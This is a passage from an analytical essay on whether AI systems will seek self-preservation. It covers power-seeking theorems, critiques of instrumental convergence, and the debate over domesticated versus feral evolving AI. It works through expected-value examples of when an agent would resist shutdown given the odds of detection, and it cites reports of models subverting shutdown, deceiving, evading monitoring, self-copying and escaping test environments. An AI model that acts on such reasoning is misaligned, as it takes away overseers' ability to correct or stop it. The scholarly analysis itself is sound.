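Self-preservation also follows only if the agent has no adequate successor, and what counts as adequate depends on the agent's goal. Omohundro wrote in 2013 that the loss of one copy matters less if many others are running. He still expected each copy to protect itself, because a system can be more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of anyone else's. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes a case in which a weaker AI instead destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goal can take control. A successor with a different goal can be worse than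 none. Suppose an agent's outcome, by its own standard, would be worth 100 if it kept running and 0 if it were shut down without a successor. A 10 percent chance of shutdown lowers the expected value by 10, or by 15 if a successor would undo the agent's work and bring the outcome to −50. An agent might therefore resist retraining, which could produce such a successor, more strongly than deletion.

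The 10 percent is the agent's own estimate, so the agent must know about the threat. If it doesn't know that anyone might switch it off, it will do nothing to prevent a shutdown, however much it would lose. Even with no successor, an agent that puts the chance of shutdown below 2 percent will not give up 2 to remove the risk.

Resistance is also worthwhile only if the effort and the risk of getting caught are small enough. Suppose operators have a 10 percent chance of noticing the attempt and will certainly switch the agent off if they do. Resisting is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 2 = 88, less than the 90 the agent expects if it does nothing. If the chance of detection is only 5 percent, resisting is worth 93 and the agent tries it. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, an overview for engineers, Chin (2026) similarly attributes self-protective behavior to a goal combined with tools and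 awareness of the situation.

Designers can try to remove any of these conditions. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses an attempt by Carissa Cullen and colleagues to train agents that have no preference between a longer and a shorter run. In a small grid world, an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. The trained agents collect nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they have, but they choose more or less at random whether to press the button. Thorstad, a philosopher, objects that this makes them less useful, because they pass up the extra coins about half the time, however many there are, even though users might want them to keep working.

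### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version of the proofs published in 2021) gave the phrase "almost any goal" a precise meaning. It used a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and each state carries a reward. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest possible total discounted reward.

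Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent can earn starting from state s, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula subtracts R(s) because power should concern only what the agent can still influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

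Suppose an agent in a hallway can switch itself off for good or enter one of three rooms and stay there forever. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the power of being off is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. A hallway that leads only to the three rooms has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three rewards. Its power is higher because an agent with more places to go can usually find a better one.

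Turner and colleagues define what is true for "most" reward functions by taking a set of rewards and counting the ways of assigning them to states. Suppose the off state and the three rooms have the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order, and the agent is so patient that only its final state matters. Being off has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so staying on is optimal in the other 18. With 99 rooms, staying on would be optimal in 99 percent of the orders.

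The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment, each reachable only through that action. If the futures open after the first action include a relabeled copy of those open after the second, the first is optimal for at least as many of the reassigned reward functions as the second. Shutdown is often a single state that leads only back to itself, so any larger set of futures is likely to contain a copy of it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the theorem covers most, but not all, reward functions in environments with the right symmetries. The theorem doesn't assume that machines resemble people or animals.

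In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner defends optimal policies as a reasonable way to formalize "highly intelligent agents". But a trained system differs from an optimal policy. Training may never find the best policy, developers don't pick a reward function at random, and, as Turner himself has argued, a trained system doesn't necessarily aim at the reward that shaped it. *The Veto Variable* therefore leaves open whether today's leading models represent shutdown as undesirable.

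In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) further objects that a real agent has only one set of values. If being off has the highest reward for the agent in the hallway, it will switch itself off, regardless of the 18 orders in which it would have done otherwise. Those orders matter only if training could easily have produced one of them instead. The theorem doesn't establish this because it doesn't model training.

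Thorstad also adds to the example a large network of connected states called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 97 states and there are only three ordinary rooms, a patient agent will prefer Dreamland for 97 percent of the reward assignments. Either designers could make most agents safe by offering them Dreamland, or an intelligent agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike and treat them as one. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer, which implies that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. This seems right, and it weakens the step from counting reward functions to predicting behavior, though it leaves the proof intact.

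Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to extend the result to trained agents. As Thorstad explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would have made it behave correctly in the states it visited during training. The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or enter other states it has never seen. If a reward function favors shutdown, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to produces another function that fits the training equally well. A sufficiently patient agent that learned this second function would stay on. If there are many such states, few of the functions the agent might have learned favor shutdown.

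Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these functions are equally likely. Someone who has learned not to steal does not become likely to steal an albino snake just because the situation is new, and the same is probably true of a language model. Learning from experience means treating similar cases alike. This is a strong objection to the theorem, but it leaves open which cases a model will treat as similar. A model trained mostly to finish tasks might treat a shutdown request as another obstacle. Thorstad accepts that models may get too little experience of shutdown requests in training, but regards this as a separate worry that the theorem does not support.

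### From having a reason to acting on it

Bostrom inferred what agents will probably do from what would help them achieve their goals. Thorstad accepts that some things would help with many goals, but denies that agents will therefore pursue them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An agent may also have many goals, some of which may conflict with its survival.

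In the example with no successor, the agent gains 8 overall by preventing its shutdown. If it also counts defying its operators as a loss of more than 8, it will comply. Predicting resistance therefore requires knowing all of an agent's goals and how much weight it gives to each. Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that defenders of instrumental convergence have not supplied the necessary assumptions about goals and weights.

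Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley proves that an agent will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing its shutdown button if it prefers what will happen when nobody presses it. He assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several familiar ways and that it does not mind having tampered with the button. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, an agent that respects people's wishes may want to keep running in general and still want to stop when someone asks.

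A shutdown request also gives the agent information. Suppose a warning from its operators convinces the agent that carrying on has a 10 percent chance of doing damage it values at −1,000. If carrying on is otherwise worth 100, its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10, so the agent does better to switch off, which is worth 0. This works only if the agent believes the warning and cares about the damage, so it would not work on the chess robot, which would learn from the request only that someone was about to unplug it.

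Thorstad replies that modern systems are not much like the chess robot. Russell imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone alive tumors because this is the fastest way to test cancer treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it refused, on the ground that this would cause needless harm. The refusal is good evidence that the model can recognize the moral objection, but weaker evidence about what a model will do in the middle of a task when it has the means to interfere. Bostrom's separation of intelligence from goals also allows for a machine that understands morality but is not motivated by it.

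Much of Thorstad's criticism addresses a stronger claim than self-preservation. He asks whether AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, or resist shutdown when continuing to run would cause such a catastrophe. An agent that cares too much about people to do either could still hide a file or delay a shutdown script to finish its work. Thorstad does not expect critics to dispute that some future systems will resist shutdown in some situations.

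In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about an agent if we knew nothing about its goals. He supposes that its desires are randomly selected and finds that rationality still biases its choices. The agent will tend to leave less to chance and to keep its present desires, as Bostrom expected. Gallow also finds some tendency to keep options open, but he doubts that disempowering people would help with this, since it might leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

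Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends more of the original claim. Tarsney defines power as the range of probabilities that an agent can give to different outcomes. For example, a project might have a 50 percent chance of success if an agent is off. If the agent is on, it can leave the chance at 50 percent by doing nothing, raise it to 70 percent by helping, or lower it to 30 percent by interfering. The agent does better by staying on whether it wants the project to succeed or fail.

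Tarsney proves a general version of this view. If one option lets an agent do everything a second option would, and also lets it shift the probabilities of outcomes at least slightly in every direction, an agent with randomly generated goals will almost certainly prefer the first. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get it. If the first option merely adds some possibilities, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. Survival usually meets the stricter condition, because an agent that stays on can do nothing and get the same result as if it were off.

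Dreamland doesn't undermine this argument, which doesn't rely on counting relabeled states. A better objection is that people might start a more capable successor only after switching the agent off. The agent then couldn't get the same result by staying on and doing nothing, so survival would no longer include everything that shutdown offers. The same problem arises if the agent would lose money or trust by resisting shutdown. Tarsney acknowledges that most real choices involve trade-offs, and proves that no measure of power of the relevant kind can rank every pair of options without information about the agent's goals. He thinks predictions are more reliable for agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

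### Whether the argument assumes that intelligence brings motivation

In an essay for Human Progress, Boudry rejects the argument because it assumes that intelligent systems have overarching goals. He argues that they need not, and he can imagine one that "simply sits there, understanding without striving". Animals have goals that persist from one situation to the next because natural selection made them that way, he argues, and people may assume that a machine's goals will be similar because the only goal-directed agents they knew until recently had evolved. A chess program tries to win only in a loose sense, within one game or even one move, and no chess engine resists being switched off just before checkmate.

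Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people have selected chess computers for strength for decades, and that they now far surpass any grandmaster without having become harder to control. He argues that a desire for self-preservation has to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection. He calls instrumental convergence weak and speculative compared with selection.

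Bostrom treats intelligence and motivation as independent and starts from an agent that already has a goal, so the charge that he derives motivation from intelligence misreads him. Intelligence matters in his argument because a more intelligent agent is more likely to notice that survival would help it reach its goal. Chess engines are not a counterexample, because they have no goals beyond the game, no information about their power supply and no means of protecting it. They do show that great skill is not enough to make a machine protect itself. Boudry extends this point to language models, which he describes as completely indifferent to interruption. A reader of the Human Progress newsletter replied by citing tests in which some models subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task.

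Boudry's objection is stronger as a question about why a machine would come to have lasting, consistent goals. Omohundro expected that a machine able to rewrite itself would remove its irrationalities, including inconsistent preferences. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. Bostrom was less sure, since an agent that never meets anyone who would exploit its inconsistencies loses little by keeping them. Tarsney is also skeptical that any sufficiently optimized agent must act as if it maximizes a single measure of value. Even perfectly consistent preferences could concern only the agent's next move.

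Boudry proposes giving AI only conditional goals with a time limit, and setting its reward to zero if it resists shutdown. With the earlier figures, an agent that cares only about reward and is certain to be caught resisting would get 90 for complying and nothing for resisting, so it complies. If it thinks people would notice only one attempt in twenty, resisting is still worth 93. The rule therefore depends on reliable enforcement, unless training also makes the agent care about following it. A time limit avoids this problem if the agent is indifferent to what happens afterwards, but people also want AI to carry out long projects. Chin points out that an agent that gives up at the first setback is useless for such work, so it has to learn which interruptions to overcome and which to accept.

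## The view that human control of copying keeps AI obedient

Boudry thinks natural selection explains selfish behavior much better than instrumental convergence does, but he doesn't expect natural selection to make today's AI systems selfish, because people decide which systems get copied. He and Friederich developed this view in *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies* that mainly answers Hendrycks. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds are meek and obedient.

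### How Darwinian a process can be

Lewontin's conditions are a minimum, which a population can exceed by a little or a lot. Godfrey-Smith, the philosopher whose stricter version of retention Hendrycks borrowed, compares evolving populations by placing them in a "Darwinian space," whose dimensions are features that a population can have to different degrees. They include how accurately individuals are copied, whether small changes in an individual's traits tend to produce small changes in its fitness, how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck, and whether specialized parts handle reproduction, as egg and sperm cells do in animals.

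Most familiar animals score high on all of these, while other populations are marginal cases. Slime molds have no clear division between reproductive cells and the rest. Empires grow at different rates depending on their strengths, but it is hard to say when one has had offspring. Most computer viruses copy themselves without varying.

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI development is a marginal case of natural selection in several ways. An animal inherits its traits from one or two parents, so its ancestry forms a branching tree. An AI company can take a method from a rival's newest model, or from an old one that nobody builds on any more, so AI lineages merge as well as branch. Engineers also make large changes, sometimes designing a system from scratch, whereas evolution in the wild mostly proceeds by small ones. It is also unclear where variation in AI would come from. Cells make about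 one error for every 100,000 letters of DNA they copy, and repair reduces this to at most one in ten billion. Hendrycks doesn't specify whether AI would vary through similar copying errors or through deliberate changes by designers.

The tangled ancestry is weaker evidence than it looks. As Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, bacteria constantly pass genes to unrelated bacteria. This hasn't made them less able to evolve, and it is one way they acquire antibiotic resistance.

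Boudry and Friederich give the most weight to a different dimension, how much intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers choose changes they expect to work, then choose which results to keep. The second choice matters more, because it would determine which traits spread even if every change were random. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with this kind of selection. He described breeders who deliberately chose their best animals, then breeders who changed a species without meaning to, and finally selection without a breeder.

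### From breeding to blind selection

Lewontin's conditions fit all three of Darwin's cases because they don't specify who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of exploiting this. He uses the minimal definition to show that AI will undergo natural selection, but his conclusion that the resulting AI will be selfish relies on blind selection, in which nobody chooses. They regard the label as merely verbal, but Hendrycks can't count breeding as natural selection and then assume that it has the same results as selection in the wild.

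Boudry and Friederich use dogs as their main example. Dogs differ in how aggressive they are, they pass some of this on to their puppies, and people often kill an aggressive dog or prevent it from breeding. Aggression toward people therefore lowers a dog's fitness, and over many generations this has produced animals that are close to the opposite of selfish. But people have also bred fighting dogs to be vicious. In domestication, Boudry and Friederich write, "everything depends on the desires of the breeders." In the worked example of the Price equation, the outcome likewise depended on what the developers wanted.

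Proponents of this view count a population as domesticated if people control its reproduction. *The concepts of “domestication” and “artificial selection”* finds this criterion in the acclimatization societies of the nineteenth century, and many modern definitions keep it. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates, but current AI models are fully domesticated. People at OpenAI decided to build and release GPT-5, whereas under natural selection GPT-4 would have produced it by competing with other models and copying itself with slight variations.

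A defender of Hendrycks could reply that domesticated things are selfish too, in his broad sense. The genes of a cocker spaniel spread because they produce floppy ears and soft fur, which people like, so one could describe the genes as manipulating the dogs' breeders. Boudry and Friederich think this description is not strictly wrong but adds nothing, because people's liking for floppy ears already explains why the dogs have them. They would call an AI system selfish only if it understood its own situation and had its continued existence among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers wanted.

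This definition is much narrower than Hendrycks's, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. The payroll program that nobody dares to remove isn't selfish by Boudry and Friederich's standard, and they give no reason to doubt that competition will produce many more like it. Their objection applies to the claim that competition will give AI a will to survive.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with them and goes further, arguing that because people select AI for satisfying its users, it should become submissive or sycophantic rather than domineering. Sycophancy is a poor example of successful breeding, however, because people reward flattery even though few would say they want an assistant that flatters them. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, shows that if deceiving human evaluators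 adds to a system's reproductive success beyond what its real ability earns, selection favors deception as well as ability. People can therefore fully control copying and still end up with systems that mislead them. Harris suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria instead of human judgment.

### Domesticated does not mean safe

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI can be dangerous even when humans control its copying. If an army bred AI for killing, the AI would still be domesticated in their sense as long as the army decided which systems to copy. They compare such an AI to the American Bully XL, a dog that people have bred for aggression and that sometimes attacks its owners.

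They also respond to Hendrycks's argument that competition leaves companies no real choice. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate accidents because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed serious security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power once predicted that competition between providers would erode safety standards, but nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy. So competition need not produce dangerous technology if customers care about safety and the law punishes companies that neglect it.

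That is a substantial condition, and it may be harder to meet for self-preservation than for plane crashes. Everyone hears about a crash, but an AI system's tendency to resist shutdown may stay hidden until somebody tries to shut it down, so customers can't easily punish a company for it. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has so many uses that regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, whereas they can for a reactor, and that engineers don't understand the inner workings of their own models. They answer the second point by comparing engineers to breeders, who knew nothing about DNA and whose potatoes sometimes turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again. Nobody, they argue, would call breeding blind in the sense that favors selfishness.

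One objection is that an AI could hide its selfishness from its breeders. Boudry and Friederich consider this nearly circular, since the AI would already have to be selfish. They add that natural selection could explain the deception only if it built up over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers ever noticing and selecting against it.

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks only conditionally. If AI systems began to copy themselves without supervision, they would be feral, like escaped farm animals that breed on their own. If the copies also varied, they would compete for computing time and money, and blind selection would take over. Boudry and Friederich expect that after many generations, AI would strive to preserve itself and aggressively resist being switched off. They borrow an illustration from the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in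 which millions of robots behind a guarded wall fight for control of a factory, and the winners use it to build their successors.

Escape from human control wouldn't necessarily lead to blind selection, however. An intelligent system might plan its own successors, which Boudry and Friederich think would be no blinder than human breeding. They also suggest that natural selection is becoming less important on Earth, since people and their livestock make up more than 96 percent of mammal mass. But *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) gives a reason to worry about systems that direct their own evolution. It compares natural selection with two faster processes, one in which systems pass on what they have learned and another, self-directed evolution, in which they also generate and select their own variants. When learning is effective enough, self-directed evolution adapts fastest. It may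 also reach the behavior favored by a mistaken objective sooner, because speed doesn't correct the objective.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry answered Boudry and Friederich in part of their article *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS). Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels founded the AI laboratory at the Free University of Brussels, and Szathmáry wrote *The Major Transitions in Evolution* with John Maynard Smith. The abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

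The article distinguishes two scenarios. In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, as in domestication. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the criteria, and systems become more common simply by spreading, persisting or taking resources, as feral AI would.

Breeding of this kind is already common in AI research. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* lists several of the article's examples. Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt repeatedly vary the instructions given to a language model to improve them, and keep those that do well on a test the researchers chose. AutoML-Zero, also using a test chosen by its researchers, started from basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some of the central ideas of machine learning.

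The best evidence for the ecosystem scenario comes from Tierra, a program the ecologist Tom Ray built more than thirty years ago. Ray filled a computer's memory with small programs that copied themselves and competed for space and processing time. He set no goal for them. Parasites soon evolved that used their neighbors' code to copy themselves. Some hosts became resistant, other programs began to exploit the parasites, and cheats invaded groups that had started to cooperate. These programs had little or no intelligence. But Ray had given them the ability to copy themselves from the start, and the dispute about AI is largely over whether and how it would get that ability.

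Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude from such cases that the danger could arrive well before AI matches human intelligence. The rabies virus is about as simple as an organism can be, yet it changes the behavior of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria filled the early atmosphere with oxygen and, without any intent, made much of the planet hostile to older forms of life. An AI that copied itself efficiently would harm people by using electricity and computers they need, even if it had no interest in them.

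### Breeding for intelligence

The three authors see a weakness in Boudry and Friederich's comparison with domestic animals. A cow that gives more milk is no better at escaping from the farm, and a sheep's wool has no effect on who decides which sheep will breed, so breeders could select for these traits for thousands of years without losing control. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, and people control animals largely because people are cleverer. The authors' institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says in a figure caption on its page *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* that selection for such ability "may erode control and weaken the alignment".

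Suppose a developer has 1,000 variants of a model, 100 of which can evade monitoring, and keeps the 50 that score highest on a programming test. If programming ability and evasion are unrelated, about 5 of those 50 will be able to evade monitoring, the same 10 percent as before. But if variants that program well also tend to be good at evasion, the number might be 25. The share would then have risen to 50 percent in a single round, even though the developer selected only for programming.

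The contrast with animals is overstated, since dogs and horses had to be manageable as well as useful, and people bred them for temperament. The Centre itself says that domestic animals became more controllable over time. Developers also select models for both obedience and ability. The three authors are right, though, that obedience and ability may conflict in AI in a way that temperament and milk yield don't in livestock, and that greater ability also makes it easier to pass a test of obedience.

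The example concerns only what the variants can do. A model that could evade monitoring may have no tendency to do so, and selection for programming skill wouldn't by itself create that tendency. The Centre's page conflates ability with tendency when it predicts that selection for intelligence will make AI systems both more able and more likely to escape control.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's other main argument is that control must be complete, because partial control selects for whatever gets around it. Widespread use of antibiotics has produced resistant bacteria this way. Suppose a million feral copies of an AI are running and 100 of them can hide. Each search by security teams destroys 99 percent of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones. The first search leaves about 10,000 ordinary copies and 50 hidden ones. If all the survivors multiply at the same rate between searches,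 hidden copies make up about 20 percent of the population after the second search and 93 percent after the third. A search that found every copy would end the process.

Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a shorter version of Boudry's case, notes that after centuries of effort people have eradicated only one infectious human disease, smallpox. Boudry accepts the argument about containment for AI that has already gone feral. The argument doesn't apply unchanged in a laboratory, where a model that slips past one test still can't multiply unless somebody copies it. But as Hendrycks argued, developers can spread a concealed trait by copying a model without knowing it has the trait.

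Feral AI might also adapt faster than bacteria do. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the three authors' suggestion that a language model could work out what it needs to survive and copy itself, then find code that does this, without waiting for a lucky mutation. They therefore want people to approve every replication and to track modified versions of models as if they were genetic material.

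### Many breeders or none

Boudry responded with a letter to PNAS, "Domesticated, not feral", which the journal published in July 2026 alongside a reply from the three authors. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry describes the letter as a condensed version of *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and continues the argument. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether current practice is leading to it.

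In their April article, the three authors had objected that Boudry and Friederich assume somebody is in charge. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone can then copy and modify them. Users, hobbyists and competitors do some of the selecting, which to the authors "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology." Even if the original developer selects for docility, a social media platform may later select for engagement, and a criminal for the ability to get past filters.

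Boudry replies that selection by many separate people can still be domestication. In the Middle Ages, thousands of farmers domesticated crops and dogs without central planning, each making their own choices, often without thinking about it. He thinks that variety among the selectors makes AI less likely to converge on a single selfish type, just as dogs have diverged into many breeds. A company that selects an AI for its power to hold people's attention may do a lot of harm, but Boudry compares this to a tobacco company making cigarettes more addictive, where the harm comes from what the company wants.

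*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) doesn't address this, so Boudry's answer goes unchallenged in the exchange. He seems right that having many selectors is different from having none, and his point about divergence is a good one where people want different things. It is less convincing for traits that most users reward without thinking. A hobbyist, a bank and a games company may have little in common, but all of them may keep whichever assistant is hardest to replace. And if millions of people select for many different traits, some will select for dangerous ones, and a single AI is enough to start a feral population.

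Traits can also spread through training data, in a way that doesn't look like breeding. *Darwin's LLMs*, by the blogger bturtel, describes research at Anthropic on "subliminal learning", in which a model that loved owls produced training data consisting only of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The people who trained the second model controlled its copying in every ordinary sense, but they could hardly have selected against a preference they couldn't see in the data.

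### Chess programs and the limits of testing

Boudry answered the claim about cognitive ability by arguing that chess computers have grown stronger without becoming harder to control. In their PNAS reply, Müller and colleagues don't mention chess. They repeat that breeding can go wrong, but give two other reasons. The first is that people can judge a complex AI system only by its outward behavior, or "phenotype", which limits how well they can test for rare catastrophic failures. The second is a trade-off between making a system useful and keeping it controllable.

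The chess example is a poor test of this concern because skill at chess doesn't help a system evade human control, while skill at programming or persuasion might. Neither side has compared systems selected by people for these broader abilities with systems selected for something narrower, so the question remains open.

Testing can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a model does something catastrophic in one task out of a million, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 99 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. Users who then give it a hundred million tasks should expect about a hundred catastrophes. Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but answers that the same was true of all domestication until recently, since breeders chose dogs by their behavior and knew nothing about their genes. This shows that people can domesticate what they don't understand, but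 not that they can do it without rare disasters, and a disaster with a dog affects far fewer people than one with a model that runs in thousands of copies.

Even so, a rare failure is not yet evidence of selection for self-preservation. A breeder can miss a poisonous potato, but this doesn't suggest that the potato is trying to survive. The argument is good evidence that a breeder can lose control of an outcome, but it isn't enough to show that breeding leads to selfish AI.

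### Whether it matters where deception comes from

The three authors had written in April that models already deceive people and keep hidden triggers despite ordinary safety measures, which makes it hard for a breeder to know what to select. Boudry answered that language models only appear to deceive. They continue stories, and will play a rogue AI if given a story about one, much as they will profess love in a romance. For natural selection to be the cause, deceptive systems would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations. He thinks deception currently lowers a model's fitness, because AI companies retrain models that deceive.

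In their reply, Müller and colleagues largely set aside the question of where deception comes from. They argue that deception gives a system leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training, and that a system with leverage might obtain the ability to copy itself with variations, which would open the way to the ecosystem scenario. This is a fair answer, because a person tricked into granting access to a server is no better off if the system was only continuing a story.

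Boudry responds by asking who would benefit. A moth whose wings mimic a larger animal doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes spread if the trick works. He argues that a deployed language model gets no comparable benefit, because its future propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. This conflicts with his earlier point about retraining. If companies retrain the models they catch deceiving them, a model that deceives them successfully is more likely to keep its traits, so its weights benefit much as the moth's genes do. Harris's model describes the same pressure. Boudry could still be right that the pressure is weak at present, but his argument about who benefits can't show this, because it depends on how often companies catch deception.

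He also concedes that even the appearance of deception can be worrying. So the reply answers his original objection about the source of deception, but it doesn't show that a deceptive model would use its leverage to reproduce. Without that step, the proposed route from deception to feral AI is only a possibility.

### How near the ecosystem scenario is

In their April article, the authors asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry thought this badly overstated. The virus behind the COVID-19 pandemic came from a lineage that had been evolving in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, whereas people have controlled the reproduction of AI throughout its history. He also found that in the authors' leading example of a move toward open-ended evolution, a self-improving coding agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, human designers had chosen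 the tests that determine which versions have offspring.

Müller and colleagues say Boudry misread the comparison. They agree that the virus had evolved in an ecosystem scenario and that AI may be only at the first steps of one. They argue that before the pandemic, people knew the routes by which animal diseases reach humans and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route in advance, since many epidemiologists had thought influenza the most likely cause of the next pandemic. This dispute is about epidemiology and regulation and has little bearing on how soon AI might go feral.

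Their evidence about timing is more direct. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, and in which models broke into other computers and placed copies there. They accept that this behavior didn't evolve, but argue that it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. Boudry doesn't discuss these experiments in his response, though they are the strongest challenge to his view that the scenario is remote. A commenter on his post also mentioned a recent incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

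Copying and escape are only part of what feral evolution requires. According to The Brighter Side of News, the April article itself named two thresholds that AI had not crossed. People still provide the maintenance that keeps systems running, and the rules under which companies deploy AI still prevent open-ended evolution. In a further letter to PNAS, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complain that the line between breeder and ecosystem is too vague for regulators to use. They propose checking a system for five properties:

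- It can create copies or new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or other modifications persist and pass to later versions.
- It has some way of producing variation, such as rewriting its own code.
- Something selects among the variants, whether a benchmark, the market or the ability to avoid detection.
- It has access to the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computing.

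An AI that copies itself onto another computer has the first and last properties. Whether it starts a lineage depends on the other three and on whether the copies last long enough for selection to act on them.

Boudry thinks that some AI will plausibly go feral one day, by accident or because someone releases it on purpose, and he supports the proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents. But he doubts that feral AI would end the world. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a true catastrophe. Obedient AI systems would help to hunt the feral ones. He also points out that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. One of his readers adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, so escaped AI might keep much of the docility bred into it, at least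 for a while.

The history of computer viruses may be a poor guide here. Farmer and Belin observed in 1990 that viruses evolved mainly when programmers rewrote them, and people have worked on both sides of the arms race Boudry describes. Software that could improve itself would remove one of the main limits on the attackers. Boudry also admits an exception to his rule about extinction, since early humans wiped out several species of large animals, but he thinks feral AI would face stiffer opposition because it would have to compete with domesticated AI.

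Müller and colleagues prefer to act before the answer is known. They invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that this principle covers the harms of a new technology but not the harms of doing without it. Opposition to nuclear power, for instance, prolonged the burning of coal and other fuels whose pollution kills people. He accepts that a narrower rule against catastrophic and irreversible risks might be reasonable if the experts who warn of them understand what it takes for a system to have goals, but he doubts that many AI researchers do.

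## Whether the two explanations compete or fit together

Hendrycks and Boudry disagree about whether competition will make AI selfish, but both think natural selection explains self-preservation better than instrumental convergence does. Some researchers who study how training shapes AI combine the two explanations, and Hendrycks does too in parts of his paper.

### The case for rivalry

A table in Hendrycks's appendix contrasts earlier accounts of AI risk with his own "evolutionary" view, and lists "fitness convergence" in place of instrumental convergence. He doesn't define the term, but his main text suggests what he means. He expects self-preservation and power-seeking to appear independently in unrelated AI systems, as eyes, teeth and camouflage did on different branches of life. The systems would share these traits because the traits help them spread, and none of them would have to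 work out that survival is useful.

Hendrycks describes the older view as concerning one AI, in the leading laboratory, that intends to disempower people and pursues its objective to the extreme. His own view concerns many AIs, which may harm people with or without intent and may lose out to rivals if they take an objective too far. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips, for example, would do badly against competitors without that obsession. He also criticizes earlier writers for relying on "fragile mechanisms", such as a training flaw that makes an AI value the means to a goal as if they were the goal itself.

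The paperclip example shows a weakness in a machine that ignores its rivals more than a weakness in instrumental convergence. An agent that plans can take into account that its rivals would probably retaliate if it resisted shutdown, so a sensible paperclip maker would hold back in exactly the situations where recklessness would get it destroyed.

Hendrycks distinguishes selfishness from self-preservation, power-seeking and collusion, which he calls common instrumental goals. A worker bee that dies for its hive and an agent that gives up resources to its offspring are both selfish in his sense, because they spread their own information. He adds that such an agent shouldn't make exact copies of itself, because a competitor that found a weakness in one could destroy them all.

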